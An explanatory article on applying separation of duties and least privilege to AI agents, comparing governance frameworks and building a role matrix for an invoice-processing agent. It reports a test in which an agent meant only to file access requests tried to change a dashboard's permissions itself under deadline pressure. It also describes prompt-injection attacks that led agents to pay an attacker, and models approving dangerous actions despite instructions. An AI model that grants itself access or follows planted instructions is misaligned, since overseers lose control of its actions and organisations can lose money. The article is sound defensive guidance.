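# Separation of duties and least privilege for AI systems and autonomous agents

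## What separation of duties and least privilege mean, and what AI agents change

Separation of duties and least privilege both limit what any one party can do inside an organisation or computer system. Separation of duties divides a sensitive process so that no single person or system can complete it. Least privilege gives a person or program only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Separation of duties comes from accounting and is much older than computing. Computer scientists wrote both principles down as design rules in the 1970s, and organisations now apply them to AI agents, which can read files, run programs and send payments with little supervision.

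### The two principles

The usual wording of least privilege comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), in which Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting stored data. They wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly so that an error can affect only what the program that made it can access. They added that when someone misuses a permission, investigators have to examine every program that held it, and least privilege keeps that number small. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may withhold that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

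The same eight principles include separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. When different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way.

Neither principle implies the other. A bookkeeper who runs a small firm's payments alone needs every permission in the payment system, so giving him all of them respects least privilege, but he can still steal. If three bookkeepers are assigned one step each but all have full access, any of them can still carry out all three steps, so the division of work isn't enforced.

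In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson applied the two-key idea to commercial data, where the main worries are fraud and error. Their rule splits a process into steps and gives each step to a different person. The rule is needed because software cannot normally check its records against the world, as Nash and Poland explain in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*. A database cannot check whether the goods arrived, for example. If different people record the order, the delivery and the payment, anyone who makes a false entry has to get it past someone else.

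To enforce the rule, Clark and Wilson had the system keep a list of permitted combinations, each naming a user, a transaction program and the data that the program may touch for that user. The system runs only the combinations on this list. They added that whoever certifies a transaction program may not run it. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, point out that the model never recorded who the certifier was, so a security administrator had to remember that restriction and enforce it by hand.

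### A payment in three steps

A company might pay its suppliers in three steps. Ana enters new suppliers and their bank details. Ben checks each invoice against the order and the delivery, then approves it. Carla releases the money to the account on the supplier's record.

If Ana could also approve invoices, she could register a fake supplier with her own bank account and approve an invoice from it. Carla would find a registered supplier and an approved invoice, and would pay. When Ben approves invoices instead, the fraud fails because he finds no order or delivery to match the invoice.

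Suppose Carla could also edit supplier records. She could wait for a genuine approved invoice, replace the supplier's bank account with her own, release the payment and then change the account back. If only Ana can edit the records, Carla can pay only the account that Ana entered.

If Ben could both approve invoices and release payments, he could approve an invoice for goods that never came, from a real supplier who shares the money with him, and pay it before anyone else looked. Requiring Carla to release the payment adds a second person, but this is the weakest of the three checks because she will catch the false invoice only if she examines more than Ben's approval.

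Each of the three holds a role, which Simon and Zurko define as a group of users, the actions they may take and the objects they may act on. A permission is one allowed action, such as editing a supplier record. A credential is the key, token or password that lets its holder use a set of permissions. If Ben learns Carla's password, he can use her permissions as well as his own, and the payment system will record what he does with hers as Carla's actions.

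Collusion defeats separation of duties. If Ana and Ben agree to split the proceeds, Ana can enter the phantom supplier, Ben can approve its invoice, and Carla will pay it while doing her job honestly. But the fraud now needs a conspiracy, which Simon and Zurko see as the deterrent, since a second conspirator raises the risk of exposure and capture. A firm can increase that risk. Clark and Wilson suggested picking at random who performs an operation, so that conspirators cannot count on being assigned together. Nash and Poland describe a hand-held device, with several thousand units in use, that authenticated a payment instruction only after one officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team had both authorised it. Managers chose the active officers afresh each day.

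### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation of duties prohibits anyone from holding two conflicting roles, while dynamic separation lets one person hold both but not use both on the same transaction.

Nash and Poland argued for dynamic separation of duties because people in offices do not keep to fixed roles. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will type in invoices when they pile up, and a supervisor will verify a complicated one herself. But in a well-run office, an officer never verifies an invoice he typed in. In their mechanism, every invoice carries a label with one slot for each type of transaction, and the system writes a user's identity into the slot when that user completes the step. Before each step, the system checks that the user may perform that type of transaction and that the user's identity appears in no other slot.

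They also considered the lunch hour, when the only person present with authority to approve a payment can't do so because they have already verified the invoice. They warned that if the rule simply stops the work, staff will borrow passwords to get around it. Their solution lets a second qualified person redo the verification, which replaces the original and frees the first person to authorise the payment.

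The word "dynamic" also has looser meanings, and the difference matters when buying or configuring software. In the simplest version that Simon and Zurko list, the only rule is that a person cannot have both roles active at once, so Ben could enter an invoice as a clerk in the morning, log out, and approve it as an officer in the afternoon. Their most flexible version, history-based separation, checks what each user has already done to each item and stops anyone from performing every step on the same item. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues observe in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* that static separation assumes the system fully controls which roles every user receives. Someone with accounts in two systems that share no records can get around it.

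For AI systems, *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measures separation of duties by the size of the smallest group of participants, human or machine, that can bring about a given outcome. In its example, a bank compensates a client. If the case handler has no access to payments, no group can do this. If the handler has direct access, one participant is enough. Requiring a separate reviewer raises the number to two, and the bank can still do everything it could before. The measure includes honest participants, so paying a phantom supplier in Ana's office counts as three because three people must act, even though only two need to be dishonest.

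### What agents change

An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a model calling tools in a loop. The model is typically a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The user states a task in ordinary language, and the model requests a tool such as email search, receives the result and makes its next request until the task is done. Each request is a tool call. For example, an agent asked to find mentions of an event in recent email and save a summary might search the mailbox, open several messages and write a file, without the user listing those steps beforehand.

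An agent could take over Ana's job, Ben's job, or all three jobs. It differs from a clerk and from ordinary payment software in ways that affect both separation of duties and least privilege.

**An agent chooses its own steps.** The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the list is accurate. An agent has no such fixed code to read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user telling an agent to comment on a particular issue in GitLab, a site where programmers manage software projects. Least privilege here means access to nothing in the user's account except that issue and its comment box, but no one can know this until the user types the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change again.

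Even when the task is fixed, the permissions an agent needs depend on how it plans to do the task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares two ways of preparing the same report. One processes approved records locally, while the other fetches a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, although the task does not. Blocking one route to an outcome may also achieve little if another stays open. The coding agent OpenCode has a planning mode that switches off its main agent's ordinary file editing but leaves the command line available. Chen and colleagues checked 599 sensitive outcomes and found that planning mode could reach the same 537 as normal mode.

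**Text that an agent reads can steer it.** Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a live case in July 2026. A fake software documentation page contained instructions for any AI agent on a coding task to buy a bogus $3 licence key by paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The security firm Zscaler ran its own agent against the page with 26 language models, and the agent paid when using four of them.

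Databases once had a similar flaw, which programmers fixed by making the database treat whatever a user entered as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get such a fix. A model only predicts the next piece of text, and nothing inside it separates instructions from data.

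He proposes an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at a company that sold computer time. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. The company kept its billing file in the same directory. A user asked for debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills. The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, but no way to specify which one it was using.

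Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the harm instead. For example, anyone who can send an invoice to an agent that reads invoices and releases payments could trick it into releasing one. He relays a rule that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Least privilege then depends on what the agent has just read as well as on its task.

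Attackers do try this, but it is less clear how often. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google's scans found a 32% rise in malicious injections on public web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However often attacks occur, their consequences depend on what the agent can do. Forcepoint points out that an agent that can send money is a better target than one that can only summarise pages.

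Written instructions to an agent are a poor substitute for withholding permissions. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had each judge 150 proposed actions five times. The models allowed the action in 78.1% of their readable decisions on dangerous actions.

**An agent can delegate.** Delegation passes part of one party's authority to another, from a user to an agent or from an agent to a sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates the purchase to two sub-agents, allowing each to buy one. Both sub-agents stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Permissions that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination, and there are formal results about this problem.

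Adding agents also does not necessarily add separation. Chen and colleagues distinguish an agent whose participation the system requires from one that can do the same thing independently. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the main agent can create child agents with as much authority as it has, so each child is another holder of the same permissions. Giving Ben's role to a second agent may fail for another reason. Jing quotes an industry analysis on why the old rule worked: "a human cannot approve their own request". Agents can approve their own requests if each can route a request through the other. Two agents built on one model may also make the same mistakes, which weakens the second check even when neither is trying to get around it.

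### Four duties and the question of administrative rights

Separation of duties for an AI system means that different people build it, grant its permissions, validate its outputs and audit its data flows. Clark and Wilson similarly barred anyone who certifies a program from also running it. A team that validates its own system can overlook defects it introduced, and an administrator who both grants permissions and audits their use can hide permissions that should not have been granted.

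Administrative rights are permissions to change settings, accounts or other parties' permissions, rather than to do ordinary work. Saltzer and Schroeder showed why these rights need separate treatment by asking whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could access file X. Answering that means checking whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people with access, and whether he can change who may change that list. An agent in O'Hara's position could start with Ana's permissions and give itself Ben's and Carla's, perhaps because it followed instructions on a web page. Every other limit on an agent therefore depends partly on whether it may hold administrative rights without human sign-off, meaning a named person's approval of a specific action before it takes effect.

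## Dividing the work of building, permitting, validating and auditing

None of the main frameworks assigns building, permitting, validating and auditing to four different parties. Most separate one pair, usually building from validating or granting permissions from auditing, and call for named owners for the rest. An organisation that wants to separate all four must combine rules from several frameworks, and many of those rules are voluntary.

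### Keeping validators apart from builders

In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls it best practice to separate the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. The framework also asks for regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. An expert from another team can therefore do the assessment, without the organisation needing a separate department.

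ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. Certification bodies audit organisations against it. It requires management to assign responsibilities and internal auditors to be objective and impartial. Its controls include verification and validation of AI systems, but none requires someone other than the developer to do this work. ISO/IEC 27001, the related standard on information security, does have a control on segregating conflicting duties, so a firm certified only to ISO/IEC 42001 may never have had to show that it segregates them.

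In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It covered quantitative models such as credit scores and asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. The guidance said this depends on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence, and that their incentives are stronger when they are more separate from development. It also said validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model, and no stake in whether it passes.

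SR 11-7 let developers and users do some of the validation themselves, provided that an independent party reviewed their work critically and carried out further checks. The agencies said that separate reporting lines could support independence but that supervisors should judge it "by actions and outcomes". One sign that validators had real influence was a record of the bank changing models because they objected.

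In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge. Challengers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But the agencies dropped the statement that validators should generally not be responsible for development or use, along with the link between separation and incentives. They added that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Internal audit keeps its distinct job of checking whether the bank's model risk practices work, without repeating the validation.

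The two texts are closer than that sentence suggests, since in 2011 the agencies also cared more about results than about organisational structure, but the default has changed. SR 11-7 treated validation by a model's own developers as an exception for which the bank had to arrange an independent review, whereas SR 26-2 requires the bank to show only that the challenge was objective and competent.

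The legal weight of the guidance changed more. The law firm Davis Polk notes that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as legally binding. The agencies now say they will not criticise a bank for departing from SR 26-2, although they may still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model risk management. They expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

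### What bank supervisors have since said about agents

A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve and the other agencies left each bank to choose controls for these systems through its own risk management. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objected that bankers would have to work out the risks of agents themselves. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked whether existing guidance on AI was "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The OCC's bulletin announcing the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said that the three agencies would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

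By October, all three agencies were asking banks what limits they place on agents, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can audit agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The FDIC separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' information technology. That request mentions agentic AI among the emerging threats, as FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports, but it sets no rule on who validates an agent.

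The OCC then addressed agents on its own in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework issued on 4 November to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of generative and agentic AI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to release a framework specific to AI. The framework applies to the banks the OCC supervises and creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the OCC told examiners that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it.

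The framework covers all four duties but does not assign them to fixed departments. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC envisages an inventory linking each use of AI to its owner, provider and permissions. Before deployment, a bank may write down which systems an agent can access and which actions need review. If the agent does something outside its approved purpose, the bank may treat that as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. Under least privilege, such an action shows that the agent's permissions were too wide, even if it did no harm.

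Uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation. Greenberg Traurig says they may also need more frequent audits, and lists least-privilege permissions among its suggested controls for agents. The OCC judges consequences by what a system can do rather than how advanced it is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* notes that agents may respond differently to similar prompts, and that their underlying models may change often or belong to an outside supplier, which is another reason not to reuse old validation methods unchanged.

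### Keeping permissions apart from audit

The clearest rule about the people who grant permissions comes from general computer security. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has one control for separation of duties and another for least privilege. US federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their systems, choosing controls based on how much harm a failure could do, and many private organisations adopt it voluntarily.

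Under AC-5, NIST's control on separation of duties, an organisation identifies and documents the duties that different individuals must hold, then defines access permissions that support the division. NIST does not supply the list of duties, but it does specify in its discussion of the control that security staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions.

AC-6, on least privilege, applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". NIST wrote that phrase for ordinary software, but it fits an agent well. Other parts of AC-6 cover privileged accounts, regular reviews of who holds which privileges, and logging the use of privileged functions.

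An organisation can therefore apply both controls to agents today, although neither specifies which duties an agent may combine. NIST is preparing versions of the catalogue for particular kinds of AI system, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (January 2026) listed the volume on agents last in the planned order of release and gave 2027 as the intended completion date for the series.

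### Dividing duties between companies

The EU AI Act mostly divides duties between companies rather than among people within one company. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes.

The division matters most for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider must manage the system's risks, test it, design it to record events and allow human oversight, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

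A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use, however, holds both roles. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. The law therefore establishes who is responsible for validation but often lets the builder do it. An agent that processes invoices will not usually count as high-risk, so most of these duties would not apply to it.

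The Act's main high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies planning around these dates should check them against the current legal text.

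Duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives these providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Under that chapter, the executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run the activities that may produce it, such as research or product development. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, provides assurance that the process works.

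### Dividing duties among agents

The frameworks so far divide work among people or companies. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, also divides it among AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that develop, sell or run agents built on large language models. This general advice has no legal force, and the agencies disclaim liability for anyone's reliance on it.

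They recommend codifying separation of duties through roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They do not define these roles, but judging by the names, one agent plans and assigns work, one reads material and one acts. Each role should have clear boundaries, and any authority one agent delegates to another should expire. No agent should be able to change its own privileges, and agents should run in isolated environments from which they cannot write to the logs.

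One of their scenarios shows what happens without such limits. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and, in another case of the confused deputy problem, uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The attack takes longer to detect because the logs show a trusted agent doing its job.

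The agencies' advice on approval is less convincing. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They do not say whether the approving agents should run on different models. If the agents share a model, a single planted instruction could mislead them all, and their combined approval would then protect no better than one agent's.

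The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious than the OCC about which tasks agents should do. They say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, while the OCC's framework anticipates agents that make payments and suggests stronger controls for them.

### The frameworks side by side

The table shows which party each framework makes responsible for each duty. "Open" means that the organisation decides.

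| Framework | Building | Granting permissions | Validating | Auditing | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Kept apart from validation | Open | Independent assessors, or experts who were not front-line developers | Open | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 800-53, AC-5 and AC-6 | Open | Minimum access; administrators do not run audit functions | Open | Kept apart from access administration | Required for US federal systems, by risk level |
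| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assigned owner | Open | Required, but the developer may do it | Impartial internal auditors | Voluntary, with certification |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Open | Provider, often by self-assessment | Provider builds in logging; deployer keeps logs and monitors | Law, with the main duties delayed |
| EU code of practice, systemic-risk models | Research and product executives | Model weights open only to authorised people and software | Risk monitoring by an executive outside research and product | Internal audit or similar, with outside help as needed | Voluntary way to show compliance |
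| Federal Reserve, SR 26-2 | Developers, who also test | Not covered | Objective, competent reviewers in any department | Internal audit checks the process | Not enforceable; excludes agents |
| OCC, November 2026 framework | Named owner for each use | Least privilege; inventory of permissions | More independent as consequences grow | More frequent as consequences grow | Aid for examiners |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Separate agents for separate functions | No agent changes its own privileges | Cross-checks by other agents and by people | No agent writes to the logs | Advice |

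The column on granting permissions has the most gaps. The frameworks written for AI models focus on whether a system's output is right and include little about who decides what the system can access. That focus suits a credit score, which has no effect until someone uses it. An agent with access to the payment system can cause a loss as soon as it acts, so an organisation that follows only a model-risk framework will miss the duty that matters most for agents, which is granting permissions.

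### Separate reporting lines or competent challenge

SR 26-2 reopened an old argument about validators. One side wants them in a department that does not answer to the developers. *Model Risk Governance*, a set of course slides on bank models, calls independence "non-negotiable" and says that validators must not report to model developers. The EU code applies a similar rule to executives. The other side cares whether validators challenge models competently and whether their challenges have consequences, whichever department they work in.

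The best argument for separate reporting lines is that pressure can bias even honest people. A validator whose manager has promised to launch an agent on Friday can, without falsifying anything, choose easier tests, accept a weak explanation or leave a doubtful result for the next version. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC described a similar bias among the users of models, who are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. Separate lines are also easy for an outsider to check, because an examiner can read an organisation chart before anything has gone wrong, whereas judging whether a validation was rigorous takes expertise and time.

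One argument for competent challenge is that an independent reviewer who does not understand the system will find few problems. Developers usually know which assumptions are weakest, and for a new kind of agent they may be the only people in the company who do. Agents also change quickly. If a separate department reviews an agent once a year but the supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, the department's report will soon be out of date. Separate departments bring their own conflicts of interest. SR 26-2 mentions misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as one that banks should manage.

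Nobody has settled the matter with data. The agencies attribute the 2026 revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and they cite no comparison of how many faults each arrangement catches. Both versions of the bank guidance require objectivity, so the disagreement is about whether a separate reporting line is the normal way to achieve it.

For most agents, a sensible minimum is a validator who did not build the agent, understands it, and can stop its release without asking the project's manager. A separate reporting line for the validator is worth the extra expense when a failure would be seriously harmful or hard to reverse, because the pressure to approve the release is also likely to be greatest in those cases.

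The argument for competence over structure does not apply to permissions and audit. Validation mainly guards against errors, which skill helps to find. Separating permissions from audit also guards against abuse, and a skilled administrator who can erase the record of his own actions is more dangerous than a clumsy one. Permissions and audit therefore need different holders, whatever an organisation decides about its validators.

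### A role matrix for an invoice agent

In the earlier example, Ana maintains supplier records, Ben approves invoices and Carla releases payments. Their company now buys a language model and builds an agent on it. The agent reads incoming invoices, compares each with the order and the delivery record, and recommends that Ben approve or reject it. Its only permissions are to read those three sets of records and write to a queue of recommendations.

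The agent creates four new duties. Dana builds it, which includes writing its instructions and connecting its tools. Emil sets its permissions, Farah validates each version before release, and Greta audits the logs. In the matrix, "own" marks a person's regular duty, "never" marks a duty they may not combine with their own, and "cover" marks a duty they may take on when a colleague is away.

| | Build | Set permissions | Validate | Audit | Edit suppliers | Approve invoices | Release payments |
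|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, developer | own | never | never | never | never | never | never |
| Emil, IT administrator | never | own | cover | never | never | never | never |
| Farah, validator | never | cover | own | never | cover | never | cover |
| Greta, auditor | never | never | never | own | never | never | never |
| Ana, supplier records | never | never | cover | never | own | never | never |
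| Ben, invoice approval | never | never | never | never | never | own | never |
| Carla, payments | never | never | cover | never | never | never | own |
| The agent | never | never | never | never | never | never | never |

Some of the prohibited pairs, such as editing suppliers and approving invoices, carry over from the earlier example, and others are needed because of the agent. If Dana could edit supplier records, she could enter a phantom supplier with her own bank account and program the agent to report a matching order and delivery. Ben might approve the invoice based on that report, and Carla would pay it. This fraud needed Ben's help in the original office, but now he only has to trust the agent.

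If Dana could set permissions, she could connect the agent to the payment system without anyone else deciding that it needed the connection. If Emil could audit, he could grant himself access to payments and leave it out of his report. Emil is also barred from holding any payment duty, because he could give himself the others.

Farah has the most freedom to cover for colleagues because the people she must be independent of are Dana, whose work she judges, and Greta, who checks hers. She may not stand in for Ben, who has a reason to want the agent passed because it saves him hours of matching invoices. SR 11-7 kept a model's users away from its validation for the same reason. She also may not cover for two colleagues at once if their duties conflict, so when Ana and Carla are both away, someone else has to replace one of them.

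In the bottom row, the agent holds none of the duties in the table. The worst an instruction planted in an invoice can do directly is produce a bad recommendation, which Ben can still reject if he looks at the order and the delivery record himself. If he approves whatever the agent recommends, the duties are still assigned as the matrix shows, but his approval no longer works as a check.

*Control 2.8*, a template for financial firms that use Microsoft's Power Platform, has a similar matrix for the agent's release. It assigns creating, reviewing, approving, deploying and configuring an agent to five different roles. It also identifies a gap that could undermine any such table. Companies often assign permissions through employee groups, but automated software signs in with its own credentials and may belong to no group, in which case group restrictions don't apply to it. Emil has to check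 the permissions on the agent's own account for the "never" in its row to have any effect.

The template, last updated in February 2026, cites the OCC's 2011 guidance as a reason to separate development from validation. The OCC rescinded that guidance two months after the update. A firm that uses the template can still keep the two separate, but it should find a current reason for doing so.

### What a five-person team can do

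Under the matrix, a small company can operate with five employees and one outsider. Dana builds the agent. Emil sets its permissions and validates it, a combination the matrix permits. Ana, Ben and Carla keep their roles. The company's outside accountant replaces Greta and receives a copy of the logs in an account where no employee can delete anything. He needs technical help to read the logs, but an hour a month may be plenty if the agent only makes recommendations.

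Many teams of five have four engineers and one person who handles all the money. They cannot permanently assign payment duties to different people, but they can involve a second person in each transaction. The person who handles the money enters suppliers and prepares payments, and the company's bank requires someone else to confirm each payment before sending it. Similarly, two developers can validate each other's agents. This is Nash and Poland's dynamic separation, and it works only if the software enforces it, because a busy team will not remember who did what.

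If only the developer understands the agent well enough to test it, the team can borrow the exception in SR 11-7. The developer runs the tests, and a colleague reviews them critically and adds some of her own. For an invoice agent, those might include an invoice with no delivery, a duplicate, a changed bank account and a page with hidden instructions. Writing these tests requires more knowledge of invoices than of AI, so the bookkeeper may be a better reviewer than another engineer.

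*Control 2.8* bases its separation requirements on who will use the agent. An agent for personal use needs no separation. For an agent shared within a team, the creator and the approver must be different people. Only agents for the whole enterprise or for customers need four different people to create, review, approve and deploy them. Any team of two or more can follow the rule for shared agents, which stops the developer from releasing an agent that nobody else has seen.

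A small team can also reduce the checks it needs by giving the agent less to do. If the agent cannot edit suppliers or release money, a fault that validation misses will do less damage, and the team can use its limited time to check the few permissions that remain. It should not save effort by letting one person both administer access and control the only copy of the logs, because the other four then cannot tell whether the other duties are still separate.

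### When one permission needs two people

Some permissions are dangerous enough that no one should be able to use them alone, even for routine work. AI laboratories treat access to model weights this way. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

When Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. Under such a rule, someone who steals one engineer's password, or an engineer who decides to take the weights, still needs a second authorised person's approval. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much space that copying them at the limited speed gives security staff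 time to notice a theft, even if the attacker has both approvals.

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who specifically target it from the threats this level of protection was meant to stop. The exclusion is reasonable given the limits of two-party approval, since an insider who knows the system may also know which colleague approves requests without reading them.

For the most capable models, the EU code also asks companies to limit access to unreleased weights to the people and software that need it. Training and serving a model both require programs that read the weights. If one of those programs is an agent, the second approval should come from a person who did not start the agent's task. Otherwise an engineer could make the request through the agent and then approve it herself.

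## Deciding which permissions an agent gets

Whoever sets an agent's permissions also decides how much damage it could do if it makes a mistake or is hijacked. They can work in five steps: give the agent an identity and an owner, list the operations its task needs, choose permissions that cover only those operations, set a date when the permissions expire, and record what they granted and why.

### The five steps

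The agent should have its own account, which no person or other program uses. Microsoft recommends creating one for each agent, recording the agent's purpose, and naming a person as its owner to approve changes and respond when something goes wrong. Dana could be the owner because she knows the agent best. Emil should still decide what access it gets, because otherwise Dana would be approving her own requests.

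Emil then lists the four operations the invoice agent needs: reading each of its three kinds of record and writing to Ben's queue. Microsoft suggests designing roles around units of work this small rather than around teams. A "finance assistant" role copied from the finance team would let the agent approve invoices and release payments, which its task does not require.

Next he turns the list into scopes, which are limits on what a credential allows. Microsoft advises limiting access by resource, data and operation. The invoice agent could be allowed to use only the purchasing system, see orders and deliveries but not suppliers' bank details, and read records but not edit or delete them. FINOS's *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, written for financial firms, adds limits by transaction value. Emil could keep invoices above €50,000 away from the agent so that Ben handles them from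 the start.

An agent's permissions should expire, even if its identity lasts for years. If the agent processes new invoices for an hour each morning, the system can issue its permissions at nine and withdraw them at ten, which is called just-in-time access. With standing access, the agent would hold those permissions all day, and anyone who stole its credential in the afternoon could use them. The withdrawal has to be automatic because, as Microsoft warns, temporary access with no expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

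Finally, Emil records each permission, who asked for it, who granted it, the business reason and when it expires. FINOS recommends keeping these records under version control so that a reviewer can see how an agent's access has changed. Greta can then compare the records with the actual permissions on the agent's account and look for any that nobody requested.

Organisations often go through these steps only once. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first task only involves reading. Users then want the agent to fix the problems it finds, and the team adds wide write access instead of listing the new operations. If Ben asked for the invoice agent to correct suppliers' details as well, Emil would have to go back to the list. He would see that correcting those details is Ana's duty and refuse.

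### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can sign in with its user's credentials, with a service account that several programs share, or with an identity of its own.

| | User's credentials | Shared service account | Agent's own identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the agent gets | Everything the user can reach | Everything that any program on the account needs | What its own task needs |
| Name in the log | The user | The account | The agent, plus the user if the credential names both |
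| Effect of cutting off access | The user may lose access too | Every program on the account stops | Only the agent stops |

Letting an agent use an employee's credentials can undo a separation of duties. If the invoice agent signs in as Ben, it can approve invoices, and the log will show Ben approving an invoice he may never have seen. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that nobody reading such a log can tell whether the employee acted, the agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

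A shared account hides who asked an agent to make a change. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products, imagines an employee, Emily, who asks an assistant for permission to view a dashboard. If the assistant grants access through a shared administrator account, the change looks legitimate, but the log contains neither Emily's request nor anyone's approval. Vuppala based the example on a real test. His team's agent was supposed to file access requests, but when a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to change the permissions itself.

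Giving an agent its own identity makes it possible to tell which agent acted, but not which of its users it acted for. Suppose an assistant can read salary files because the head of personnel uses it. If the file system checks only the assistant's permissions, a junior employee can get the same files by asking the assistant, which is another case of the confused deputy problem.

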